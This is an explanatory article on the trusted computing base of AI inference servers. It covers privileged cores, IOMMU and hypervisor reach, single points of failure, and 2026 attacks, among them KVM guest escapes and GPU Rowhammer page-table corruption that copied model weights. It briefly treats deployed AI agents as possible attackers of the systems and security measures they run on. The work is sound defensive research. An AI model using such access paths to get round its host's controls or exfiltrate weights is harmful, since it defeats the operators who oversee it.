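# Limiting privileged access in the trusted computing base of AI systems

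## What an AI system trusts, and what each trusted part can access

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of components whose misbehaviour could violate a given security property. On a server that runs an AI model, the TCB usually includes the operating system's kernel (the central program that manages memory, devices and other programs), the firmware that starts the machine, and often the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. A component's access can place it in the TCB even if it has no security function. For example, a network card that can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the program that checks passwords, so it belongs to the TCB of everything those passwords protect.

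Some members of the TCB, called privileged cores, can read, write or remap memory that belongs to many other components. Kernels are the standard example. A component's reach is everything it can read, change or cause to happen, directly or through components that act for it. A privileged core commonly has far more reach than its job requires. For example, a kernel has to allocate memory to each program, and on an ordinary machine it can also read what the program stores there, though it rarely needs to.

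The components in a TCB, and therefore its size, depend on the property it must protect. Suppose a company serves a language model from a rented machine and wants to keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) secret. The TCB for secrecy includes every component that can read the memory holding the weights. A controller that can cut the power but cannot read memory is outside that TCB, but it is in the TCB for keeping the service running.

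A component is trusted if it can break the security property, and trustworthy if there is evidence, such as a correctness proof or thorough testing, that it is unlikely to do so. An operator who installs a network card with unexamined firmware may be trusting that firmware with everything in memory, even if nobody decided to. Engineers can gather evidence that the component is trustworthy, or restrict its access until the property no longer depends on it.

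### Origins

Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, concluded that no commercially available system could support this safely. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could run his own programs to alter the operating system or get around it.

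The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a matrix, with the active parties in rows, the things they use in columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required that any implementation be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

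Anderson then assessed a Honeywell mainframe, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, against that standard. A bounds register in the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. The supervisor could not itself qualify as the reference monitor, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers had broken into it more than once. Anderson's general rule, which already contained the idea of a TCB without the name, was that any program running with the checks off counts as part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements.

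Anderson explicitly left several problems out of the concept, which assumed that the system had identified its users correctly, that physical security and protected communications were in place, and that the hardware worked. A company that rents a machine in someone else's data centre does not control the machine's physical security, so a good part of the modern difficulty comes from the problems he left out.

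Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching them from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. One principle, least privilege, is that a component gets only the access its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They also argued that protection mechanisms should be small and simple. Normal users do not try improper accesses, so normal use will not reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted access path. Only close inspection will find it, and that is feasible only when the mechanism is small.

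The US Department of Defense (1985) made "trusted computing base" (TCB) a standard term in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The glossary defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", but the criteria also require builders to design the system so that nothing outside the TCB needs to be trusted. A network card that can rewrite the kernel therefore belongs in the TCB, even though it doesn't seem to be a protection mechanism. The Department also warned that confidence in a TCB falls as its code grows, and that even a correct TCB depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance.

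In *Computers at Risk* (1991), the National Research Council considered the Orange Book only an interim stage and noted that its sponsors had aimed it largely at vendors of centralised systems. The Orange Book's vocabulary has stayed in use longer than its grades.

### How hardware keeps programs apart

Modern processors replace the bounds register with page tables, which are more flexible. A processor runs at one of several privilege levels. Ordinary programs run in user mode, and the kernel runs in kernel mode. Certain instructions, including the one that selects the page tables, work only in kernel mode.

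A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which a unit in the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. The tables map memory in blocks called pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. Each entry gives the location of one physical page and includes flags that control whether the program can write to the page or execute code from it, and whether user-mode programs can access it at all. If a virtual address has no entry, the processor stops the access and passes control to the kernel, so a program cannot address memory that its tables omit. Because the kernel writes the tables, they restrict every program but not the kernel itself.

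Looking up a translation in a table on every memory access would be slow, so processors keep recent translations in a cache. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that, like this one, gains speed by storing the result of a permission check, because a change in permission then has to reach every stored copy. When a kernel takes a page away from a program, it also has to clear the cached translation on every processor core that may hold it, or the program will keep its access to the page.

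A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into isolated virtual machines, each running its own kernel (the guest kernel). Guest kernels write their own page tables, so the processor provides a second stage of address translation that only the hypervisor controls. Let *g* be the guest kernel's tables and *h* the hypervisor's. A program's virtual address *v* then translates to the physical address *h*(*g*(*v*)). The guest kernel can set *g* to anything, but every result still passes through *h*, so a corrupted guest kernel can reach only the pages that *h* maps. Two virtual machines have separate memory if their second-stage tables map no pages in common, except those the hypervisor shares on purpose. Since the hypervisor writes *h* for every virtual machine, it can access the whole machine.

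None of this restricts devices, because direct memory access (DMA) lets a disk controller, network card or GPU read and write main memory without going through the processor or its page tables. A separate unit, the IOMMU, limits each device to the pages listed in a table that the kernel or hypervisor fills in. If the operator leaves the IOMMU off, or maps all of memory for convenience, every device can access all of main memory. Even a carefully written table grants access by whole pages, so giving a device a small buffer also exposes any unrelated data on the same page. Caching is also a problem here, because some operating systems delay clearing old IOMMU translations to save time. Until they clear them, the device can still use memory that the kernel has taken back.

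Firmware runs below the operating system. It runs first when the machine starts, configures the memory and the processor, and loads the next program, which it can alter before running it. Some of it stays active after startup. On common server processors, a special interrupt suspends the operating system and runs firmware code in a mode that the kernel can neither inspect nor block. This code has traditionally had access to all physical memory. Many processors also contain a small security processor with its own firmware, which helps start the main cores.

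Each of these boundaries depends on the layer beneath it. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a practitioner's essay, describes how the cloud changed who controls that layer. A kernel can isolate processes because it sits below them, and a hypervisor can isolate virtual machines for the same reason. The classical guarantees assumed that the person relying on a boundary also controlled the layer under it, but in the cloud, someone other than the customer runs the hypervisor, the firmware and the building.

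### What needs protecting, and from whom

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information published on 29 January 2026, names four things that a successful attack on an AI system could involve:

- theft of AI models, including their weights
- compromise of sensitive data that the system processes
- attempts to modify the system's behaviour or disrupt the service
- compromise of systems and security measures through the actions of deployed, autonomous agents

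The call supports a joint research programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. It offered no contract or funding. Officials wanted evidence on threats, costs and the maturity of defences, and listed eight possible research areas, from secure boot to monitoring the fast links between accelerators.

The threats target different properties, so they have different trusted computing bases (TCBs). Stealing the weights requires only read access, and one success is enough because the owner cannot recall a copy. Changing the system's behaviour requires write access to the weights or to the code that uses them. User data (prompts, uploaded documents and the model's answers) needs protection from both kinds of access, since an attacker could read secrets or alter the model's reply.

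Signing keys and logs also belong on the list. A server uses a private key to prove its identity to clients or to sign its records. The key is tiny compared with the weights, but anyone who copies it can impersonate the server from another machine, even after the break-in ends. Logs mainly need protection from tampering, because an intruder who can edit them can remove evidence of the rest of the attack. In 1985, the Department of Defense made it a basic requirement that systems protect audit records from modification and destruction, so that investigators could detect violations afterwards.

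The UK list describes harms but mostly does not name the attackers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) identifies possible attackers on rented infrastructure. During ordinary inference (running a trained model to answer requests), prompts, generated text and weights all sit unencrypted in the host's memory and on the links between components, where the hypervisor, the host operating system, another tenant or someone with physical access could reach them. The operator's own software has this access by design, whereas another tenant must first find a fault in the isolation. *CloakLM* (2026), which concentrates on weights in GPU memory, adds GPUs that share the same interconnect without taking part in the work, and observers who tap the bus between processor and GPU. It focuses on inference because training usually happens on tightly controlled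 infrastructure, while deployment puts the finished weights on other people's machines.

The agents in the fourth threat resemble Anderson's malicious user more than an outside attacker, because an AI agent has legitimate access and may run code as part of its job. The TCB of such a system includes the software that holds credentials and carries out the model's actions. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* traces most real-world failures to that connecting code rather than to the model itself.

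### One inference server, part by part

One example is a machine with several GPUs in a commercial data centre. The operator runs a hypervisor and has assigned the GPUs to one customer's virtual machine. The IOMMU is on, with a table for each device that limits it to the memory it needs. Memory is not encrypted while in use.

A prompt arrives encrypted at the network card, which writes it by DMA into a buffer in main memory. The guest kernel passes the buffer to the model server, the program that handles requests. The model server decrypts the prompt, converts it into tokens (the units of text the model processes) and queues the work for a GPU, using memory that the GPU driver has set up. The GPU fetches the tokens by DMA, combines them with the weights in its own memory and builds a KV cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for text it has already processed. The answer returns along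 the same route. Network encryption covers only the ends of this path, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for protecting the whole path: prompts encrypted before they enter, weights protected in accelerator memory, computation isolated from the host, and outputs encrypted until they reach their recipient.

The model server runs in user mode, with no special hardware privilege, but it loads the weights and holds the prompts of many users at once, usually in a single address space. Page tables separate processes, so they can't separate two users whose requests share one process. The model server is therefore a privileged core for the property that one customer cannot read another's conversation.

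The guest kernel can read and change all memory in the virtual machine, including the weights as they move from disk to GPU and the model server's code while it runs. The GPU driver has a much narrower task. It allocates GPU memory, builds the GPU's own page tables and submits work. On Linux, however, the main part of the driver runs in kernel mode, inside the guest kernel's address space, so a fault in the driver exposes whatever the kernel can access. GPU firmware runs on small processors within the GPU and can typically access the GPU's memory and any main memory the IOMMU opens to the device.

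The hypervisor can read or alter any page of the virtual machine's memory. It can also pause the machine, copy its entire state, or restart it from an old copy. GPU memory is exposed too, because the processor reaches parts of it through ordinary physical addresses, which the hypervisor can map for itself. The host firmware has at least as much power, since it starts the hypervisor.

A network card needs access only to its packet buffers, and a tight IOMMU table gives it little more. In AI clusters that split a large model across machines, however, operators let network cards transfer data directly to and from GPU memory to avoid going through main memory. The IOMMU must then allow the card to access regions that may hold unencrypted intermediate results or weights. Many of these cards also run substantial software of their own.

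The management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard, with its own processor, firmware and network connection. Administrators use it to restart a machine, view its console or install an operating system remotely, and it stays on when the server is off. It may be unable to read main memory directly, although on some boards it can perform DMA. Its indirect access is broader because on many servers it can rewrite the host firmware. Unless something else checks that firmware, the controller gains the firmware's powers at the next restart.

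The table below uses Anderson's matrix to show what each part can do on this server, regardless of what its designers intended.

| Part | Model weights | Prompts and answers | Signing key in the model server's memory | Logs on the local disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | read, change | read, change, for all its users | read, use | add entries, true or false |
| Guest kernel, including GPU driver | read, change | read, change | read, change | read, change, delete |
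| Hypervisor and host firmware | read, change | read, change | read, change | read, change, delete |
| GPU firmware | read, change in GPU memory | read, change in GPU memory | none, if the IOMMU table is tight | none, if the IOMMU table is tight |
| Network card | regions open to direct transfer | encrypted traffic, and regions open to direct transfer | none, if the IOMMU table is tight | none, if the IOMMU table is tight |
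| Management controller | through firmware it replaces | through firmware it replaces | through firmware it replaces | through firmware it replaces |

Each column shows a TCB, which a design change can shorten. The customer could move the signing key into a separate hardware module that signs on request and never releases the key. While corrupted, the guest kernel could still get false statements signed, but it could not copy the key. Similarly, if the model server immediately sends each log entry to another machine that only accepts additions, the guest kernel can no longer change or delete entries that have arrived. It can still falsify new entries, and the network card can still drop them.

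## When a privileged core is a single point of failure

A single point of failure for a security property is a component whose corruption alone is enough to violate that property. An attacker might corrupt a component by exploiting a flaw in its code, by supplying a malicious update, or by recruiting someone who administers it. The argument that a privileged core, such as the hypervisor on the inference server, is a single point of failure for the whole system has three premises:

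- The core can reach all the memory that the system protects.
- An attacker can corrupt the core.
- No other component limits what the corrupted core does, or detects it in time to prevent the harm.

If all of these hold, corrupting the core defeats the system. The premises about reach and limits are enough to make the core a single point of failure, even if nobody has yet managed to corrupt it. The chance of corruption determines how much this weakness matters.

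### Reading, altering and halting

Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, divides security properties into confidentiality (who may learn what), integrity (which changes may happen) and availability (when the system must respond). A corrupted core violates confidentiality by reading data, integrity by altering it and availability by halting.

Theft of model weights, alteration of them, and a halted service differ in what the owner can do afterwards. Detecting a theft does not make the weights secret again. If the weights are altered, the owner can reload a clean copy once someone notices, although users may already have acted on wrong answers. A halted service is obvious at once, and another machine can take over. Detection therefore does little to support the premise about limits when the threat is someone reading the weights, and much more when the threat is someone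 altering them.

A core can also lose one of these powers and keep another. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes a processor feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never holds. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and can stop it at any time, so it remains a single point of failure for availability. AMD's design does not attempt to prevent this, so customers who need continuous service have to get it another way, such as by running on several clouds. Secrecy and availability can also conflict. Schneider points out that a system that does nothing leaks no secrets, so an operator who suspects a theft may want some component to be able to halt everything.

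### Access that a component can grant itself

The current page tables and device tables determine what a component can access. A component that can rewrite those tables can give itself more access. For example, a kernel can mark its own code read-only to protect against accidents, but it can also remove the mark or map the same page a second time with write permission.

*ReZone* (2022) describes this problem in TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that runs sensitive programs under a separate, trusted operating system. The trusted operating system writes its own page tables, so an attacker who controls it can add entries for the memory of the ordinary operating system, other trusted programs, and even the secure monitor, which runs at a higher privilege level. The monitor cannot prevent this. The trusted operating system does not need this access for its typical work, so *ReZone* argues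 for removing the excess access while letting the operating system keep its role.

*FlexOS* (2021) presents an operating system whose builders choose which components to isolate from one another. Whatever they choose, a few components stay in the TCB, including the memory manager and the scheduler. The memory manager stays because it can change the page tables to reach any compartment. The scheduler stays because it can change a sleeping thread's saved registers, which changes what the thread does when it wakes.

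An engineer can find a component's full reach by drawing an arrow from X to Y wherever X can change Y's code or the tables that control Y, then following the arrows from that component. NVIDIA's security team found one such arrow when it tested a server's management controller. An exposed interface let the controller write to the flash chip that holds the host's startup firmware and settings, and the team used it to turn off Secure Boot, the check that a machine starts only signed software. Further arrows lead from the firmware to the hypervisor and every virtual machine.

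GPU designs differ in whether control of the kernel driver also gives control of the GPU's firmware. According to *FAARM* (2025), the kernel driver for Arm's Mali GPUs typically loads the firmware for a microcontroller inside the GPU. Someone who controls the driver can substitute firmware that reads protected GPU memory or silently changes an AI model's output. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the driver also delivers firmware, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that a security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. This check prevents someone who controls only the driver from substituting firmware, but anyone who holds NVIDIA's signing key could still sign malicious firmware that the GPU would accept.

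### How likely corruption is

A defender of privileged cores can still argue that a good core is small and has been proved correct. The part of *FlexOS* that must always be trusted has about 3,000 lines of code when it uses one of Intel's memory protection features, and engineers have proved whole kernels correct.

A proof of this kind is strong evidence that an attacker cannot corrupt the core by exploiting its code. It does not cover an administrator who loads a different program, a thief who has the signing key, or a fault in the underlying hardware. It also does not reduce the core's privileges, so a corrupted core could do as much damage as it could without the proof.

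The probability of corruption depends on exposure as well as size. In *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware*, Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues (2022) call a component strongly trusted if it must withstand hostile inputs, and weakly trusted if it only has to work correctly when not under attack. A bank must strongly trust a kernel that runs its program beside a malicious one. If the bank's program has the kernel to itself, weak trust is enough, meaning that the kernel must handle ordinary requests correctly and must not have arrived with a backdoor. Testing can support weak trust fairly well. Strong trust in a large kernel is much harder to justify. Yao and colleagues counted about 1,500 reported vulnerabilities in Linux between 2016 and the time of writing.

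AI agents leave the components beneath them more exposed to attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB. Any interface the model can call must then withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must handle any system call from a hostile program. In Yao and colleagues' terms, software that needed only weak trust when serving a cooperative program needs strong trust when serving an agent.

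Attackers may also become more capable. Unmitigated Risk quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, excess attack surface becomes 10 to 100 times as great a liability. The multiplier is a supposition that the essay doesn't support with measurements. But as attackers improve, an estimate of how hard a core is to corrupt can become outdated even if the core doesn't change. A limit on what the core can reach doesn't depend on that estimate, as long as the mechanism that enforces the limit keeps working.

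### Limits from other components

Another objection is that some other component may restrict what the core can do, as a hypervisor restricts a guest kernel through the second-stage page tables.

The Nested Kernel project does something similar inside a single kernel. In an ordinary kernel, an exploit in any part gives the attacker the whole kernel's privileges. Nested Kernel adds a small inner kernel to FreeBSD, an established operating system, and write-protects the page tables so that every change must go through the inner kernel. The rest of the kernel keeps its existing memory access but can no longer extend it by rewriting the tables.

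The objection succeeds for the outer kernel, which is no longer a single point of failure for the memory that the inner kernel protects. The inner kernel is now the single point of failure for that memory, but this is still an improvement because it is much smaller and has one narrow task, which makes it easier to examine. A restraint would achieve nothing if the core could switch it off, so control must run only from the restraining component to the core.

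Detecting a corrupted core similarly requires a log that the core cannot rewrite. Unmitigated Risk recommends an append-only log that several independent witnesses also sign, so that an operator cannot show different histories to different readers. But the operator still chooses what to submit, so a corrupted hypervisor could copy the weights without recording it, and the log would remain consistent.

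### Something must always be trusted

The most general objection is that every system has to trust something, so a core is not flawed just because everything depends on it. Yao and colleagues agree with the premise. A program needs every component it uses to work correctly at least when nobody is attacking, so no design can require less than weak trust.

However, the lower bound does not require any single component to have access to everything. To show this, Yao and colleagues built a prototype phone platform from separate domains, each with its own processor and memory: at least one for sensitive programs, one for the ordinary operating system, one for each input or output device, and one for a resource manager that shares them out. The domains communicate only through hardware mailboxes, and no software can change the boundaries between them. The resource manager's ability to halt activity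 is also limited, because once it has granted a program the use of a mailbox for a set time or number of messages, it cannot take the mailbox back early or reset the domains at either end.

The paper estimates the extra hardware at 1–2% of a modern phone chip. The prototype's sensitive programs ran on microcontrollers powerful enough for banking or controlling an insulin pump but far too weak for a large language model. The prototype shows that an all-powerful privilege level is a design choice, but not that an AI server could do without one for a similarly small hardware overhead.

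The objection is still partly right. A member of a TCB is necessary for a property if corrupting that member alone can violate the property, so every necessary member is by definition a single point of failure. Redundancy can make a member unnecessary for one property but not for another. When three processors vote, a single corrupt one cannot change the result, but it can still leak whatever it reads. Since no system can remove all its single points of failure, calling a component a single point of failure is not very informative unless one also names the property it can violate.

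It is more useful to ask how many properties and how much memory depend on a component. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a design for AI agents in which each stage of processing signs what it passes on. Each key is a single point of failure for something, but much more depends on a root key, which authorises whole chains of actions, than on the key of a single stage. An attacker who steals a root key defeats every guarantee based on it. One who steals a stage's key can impersonate that stage, but the resulting chain still has to pass all the other checks.

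### Who can do what on the inference server

The table below applies this question to the inference server described earlier, still with tight IOMMU tables and unencrypted memory. R means the component can read the asset, A means it can alter the asset, and H means it can halt the asset's use. Brackets mark powers the component lacks now but can obtain by changing tables, code or settings, or by directing another component. Each component can have at most 12 powers, three over each of the four assets.

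| Component | Weights | Prompts | Signing key | Audit log | Powers now | Including self-granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | R A H | R A H | R A H | R A H | 12 | 12 |
| GPU driver | R A H | R A H | R A H | (R A) H | 10 | 12 |
| GPU firmware | R A H | R A H | none | none | 6 | 6 |
| Management controller | (R A) H | (R A) H | (R A) H | (R A) H | 4 | 12 |
| Model server | R A H | R A H | R A H | H, add entries | 10 | 10 |

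The hypervisor has full privileges from the start. It can read and write host memory, and it controls the devices it presents to the virtual machine, including the disk.

The GPU driver comes close to being a single point of failure. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's kernel driver can access any GPU memory. The driver writes the entries in the GPU's page tables. Each entry has a field that specifies whether the page is in the GPU's own memory or in main memory, so the driver chooses which one the GPU uses. The driver has power over the signing key because it runs inside the guest kernel.

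The firmware row describes the most trusted of the three levels at which NVIDIA's firmware runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* states that code at that level can access nearly everything on the chip, and that the microcontrollers running it can transfer data to and from both GPU memory and main memory, subject to a protection unit. Gu and colleagues explain that a GPU needs its code and data unencrypted in its own memory to compute, so encryption cannot easily remove the entries for weights and prompts. The "none" entries assume that the host survives a GPU failure and that the driver safely handles whatever the GPU writes into shared memory, which Lin and colleagues showed a driver can fail to do. Even when both assumptions hold, corrupted firmware can change an answer before the model server signs it, and so get a valid signature on a false answer without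 accessing the signing key.

The management controller has the widest gap between present and potential powers. At first it can only cut the power, but it can obtain everything else by rewriting the host firmware. On some machines it can reach memory without rewriting the firmware. In *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, Iooss (2019) cites published work showing that a compromised controller on HP servers could read and write main memory by DMA. He expected similar access on other makers' machines. For a server with such access, the controller's powers over weights, prompts and the key should be listed without brackets, because it has them from the start.

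The counts are crude, since they give reading the weights the same value as halting the log. They are more informative when compared with what each component needs for its job. The model server has to read the prompt and the weights to answer a prompt. The GPU driver doesn't need the signing key or the audit log, so half of its 12 powers are excess. A hypervisor has to allocate memory and processor time, which gives it the power to halt. But AMD's design shows that it can do this work without reading or altering what the virtual machine stores, so eight of its powers are excess.

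The amount of memory each component can reach also matters. Gu and colleagues tested a server with eight GPUs of 80 GB each. Corrupted firmware on one GPU can reach only that GPU's 80 GB, unless the operator lets the GPUs read each other's memory. The hypervisor can reach all 640 GB. However, eight GPUs of the same model normally run the same firmware, so they share any flaw in it. How much this reduces the benefit of separation depends on how likely such a flaw is.

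### Splitting one core into four

Suppose one core guards all of a provider's data, and an attacker has an illustrative 2% chance of corrupting the core in a given year. The provider replaces the core with four parts. Each part guards a different quarter of the data, cannot reach the other quarters, and has the same 2% chance of corruption.

If the parts fail independently, the chance that all four survive the year is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, so the chance of losing some data rises from 2% to about 7.8%. The chance of losing everything falls from 2% to 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. The expected share lost is still 4 × 2% × ¼ = 2%.

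The provider has exchanged rare total losses for more frequent partial ones, which is worthwhile if losing everything is more than four times as bad as losing a quarter. This may be true of model weights, because a quarter of a model is probably much less than a quarter as useful to a thief. It is less true of customers' conversations, because four leaks of a quarter each expose about as many people as one leak of everything. To reduce the expected share lost, the provider needs parts that are harder to corrupt than the original core. If their smaller size cut each part's chance of being corrupted to 0.5%, the chance of losing some data would be back at 2%, and the expected share lost would be 0.5%.

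Splitting the core must also divide its privileges. If all four parts hold a copy of the same signing key, an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them, and the chance of exposure rises from 2% to 7.8%. Schneider points out that replication works against confidentiality because each additional copy gives the attacker another opportunity. If the service needs all four parts to run, the chance that it halts rises in the same way.

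The figure of one in six million holds only if failures are independent. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or process makes several components fail together. According to *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), such a failure in software requires both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that links the components. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation (Jones, 2025), reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Adding redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure.

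A simple model shows the effect. Let *p* be each part's chance of corruption, *n* the number of parts, and β the fraction of corruptions that come from a shared cause and so affect every part at once. The chance of total loss is then approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2%, *n* = 4 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.2% and the independent term is about 0.00001%. Total loss is roughly 12,500 times as likely as under independence, but still only one tenth as likely as with the single core. Adding more parts hardly helps, because the shared term does not depend on *n*.

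| Arrangement | Some data lost | All data lost | Expected share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Four parts, independent | 7.8% | 0.00002% | 2% |
| Four parts, a tenth of failures shared | 7.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Four parts that always fail together | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Jones's figure of one tenth describes engineering failures, and there is little reason to expect the same fraction under attack. Identical copies protect well against a failing power supply, but an attacker who has broken into one copy will try the same method on the rest, and Schneider expects it to succeed. Four copies of the same code share its flaws, so β may be close to 1, which puts the provider in the last row of the table.

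Different code from a single vendor has a similar weakness, because one stolen signing key or malicious update could corrupt all of it. Confidential computing can create the same weakness across cloud providers. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that AMD's design replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. They also cite researchers who extracted a root secret from the first generation of these processors and could then forge evidence of what a machine was running. If a customer spreads a service over four clouds that all use the same AMD processors, a flaw in those processors could affect all four, even though each cloud has a different operator.

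Jones recommends components that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers, and share no control, power or location. Unmitigated Risk describes a partial example, a digital certificate service that the essay's author is building. One compartment approves requests and another issues certificates. Each has its own software and keys, but both run on Amazon's cloud. The long-term signing keys are in separate hardware from another manufacturer. A flaw in Amazon's isolation could let an attacker corrupt both cloud compartments at once. The attacker might then request false signatures but could not copy the long-term signing keys.

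Diversity helps most when an attacker has to defeat every part. If defeating any one part is enough, as when four different programs hold the same key, the attacker can choose the weakest.

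## How privileged components have been corrupted

A privileged core's access is harmful only if an attacker can corrupt the core. In 2026, researchers showed several times that attackers can do this on the kinds of machine that run AI models, starting with only a rented virtual machine or an ordinary GPU program.

### Flaws in the host kernel

KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that lets Linux act as a hypervisor, and many clouds use it. Because KVM runs inside the host's kernel, the isolation of its virtual machines also depends on the rest of that kernel. Researchers disclosed at least three escapes from guest to host in 2026.

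In June, independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed ITScape, which nobell.fr describes as the first such escape on Arm processors. The flaw was in the virtual interrupt controller, which passes device signals to a guest. The controller's code did not account for certain operations happening in an unexpected order, so a guest could corrupt the host kernel's memory.

In July Kim disclosed Januscape, a vulnerability that affects Intel and AMD processors. It involves nested virtualization, in which a customer runs further virtual machines inside a rented one. An address then needs three translations, but the processor performs only two, so KVM merges two of the translation tables in software and reuses merged tables where it can. According to Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026), KVM chose a table to reuse by comparing the guest's page number,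 without checking what the table was for. As a result, KVM could use memory that the kernel had already freed and given to something else.

The attacker needs administrator rights inside a virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have, and a host that allows nested virtual machines. Kim published a demonstration that crashes the host, along with every other virtual machine on it. He says a second exploit runs code on the host as root, the Linux administrator account, which would expose the other virtual machines' memory. He has withheld that exploit, so outsiders cannot confirm this claim. Google nevertheless paid him $250,000 through its reward programme for KVM escapes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks using the flaw.

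PwnEscape, which Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai disclosed in October, is a flaw in the host kernel's networking code rather than in KVM, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. This code handles packets from guests. To save work, a guest can leave a packet's checksum for the host to fill in and specify where to write it. The kernel checked the packet's header, then wrote the checksum to the specified location, which could be inside that header, but kept relying on the earlier check. The altered header made the packet look longer than it was, so the kernel sent 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory along with it.

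Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* describes two separate results for PwnEscape. Vercel, the cloud company whose security contest prompted the research, confirmed a leak of host memory on its production servers. Yibelo's team took full control of a host only on its own laboratory machines. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, written before the technical details came out, called PwnEscape a KVM flaw and relayed a claim of full access across tenants. Nobody has publicly confirmed any malicious use.

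The attack also requires more access than some headlines suggested. Gerke points out in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine on the host, and cannot attack an arbitrary Linux server by sending it packets over the internet. The Linux kernel's own security team rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed that the attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. The difference hardly matters for a customer who rents the whole virtual machine, because that customer already has those privileges.

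The laboratory takeover used Firecracker, Amazon's small program for running virtual machines on KVM. Yibelo ran it as root and without its jailer, a companion program that confines Firecracker on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division about a flaw in the jailer, describes the jailer as a second line of defence if a user escapes from the virtual machine. iTnews suggests that the jailer would have limited what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker, which seems right if the attacker controls only the Firecracker process. But PwnEscape also let the researchers read and write host memory. The host kernel enforces the jailer's limits, so an attacker who can change the kernel's memory may be able to remove those limits. The demonstration did not test this. AWS said that its own virtual machine and container services were unaffected.

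Containers are less isolated than virtual machines because every container on a machine calls the same kernel directly. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a kernel flaw that let a user inside a container become root on the host. The attack also bypassed SELinux, a set of access rules for programs, including those in containers, because the attacker had corrupted the kernel that enforces those rules. The flaw was one of several that year. A running bulletin from AWS (2026) lists another, copy.fail, which affected seven kernel versions of Amazon Linux.

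### Memory errors that rewrite a GPU's page tables

Correct code can still fail if the hardware changes the data it stored. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of small cells. A program that accesses one row very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even if those rows belong to another program. This effect, called Rowhammer, can also corrupt page tables, because they are stored in memory too. A flipped bit in a page table entry can make the entry refer to a different page.

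GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, published in 2026 by three research teams, attacked NVIDIA GPUs by flipping bits in memory. Each attack started from an unprivileged program on the GPU. A flipped bit redirected one of the program's own page table entries to point to a page table. The program could then write page table entries that gave it access to all of the GPU's memory. The attacks broke the assumption that only the driver can change a GPU page table.

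Lin and colleagues tested GPUBreach on an RTX A6000, a 48 GB GDDR6 workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. They recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges and copied a language model's weights from a running inference server. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while it was in GPU memory. This reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, with little change in speed. Checking the weights would not have revealed the tampering, because the weights were intact.

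The attacker can also change the field that selects GPU memory or main memory, making the GPU access the host's memory instead of its own. If the IOMMU is off, this gives the attacker access to all of main memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge require the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in the machine's startup settings.

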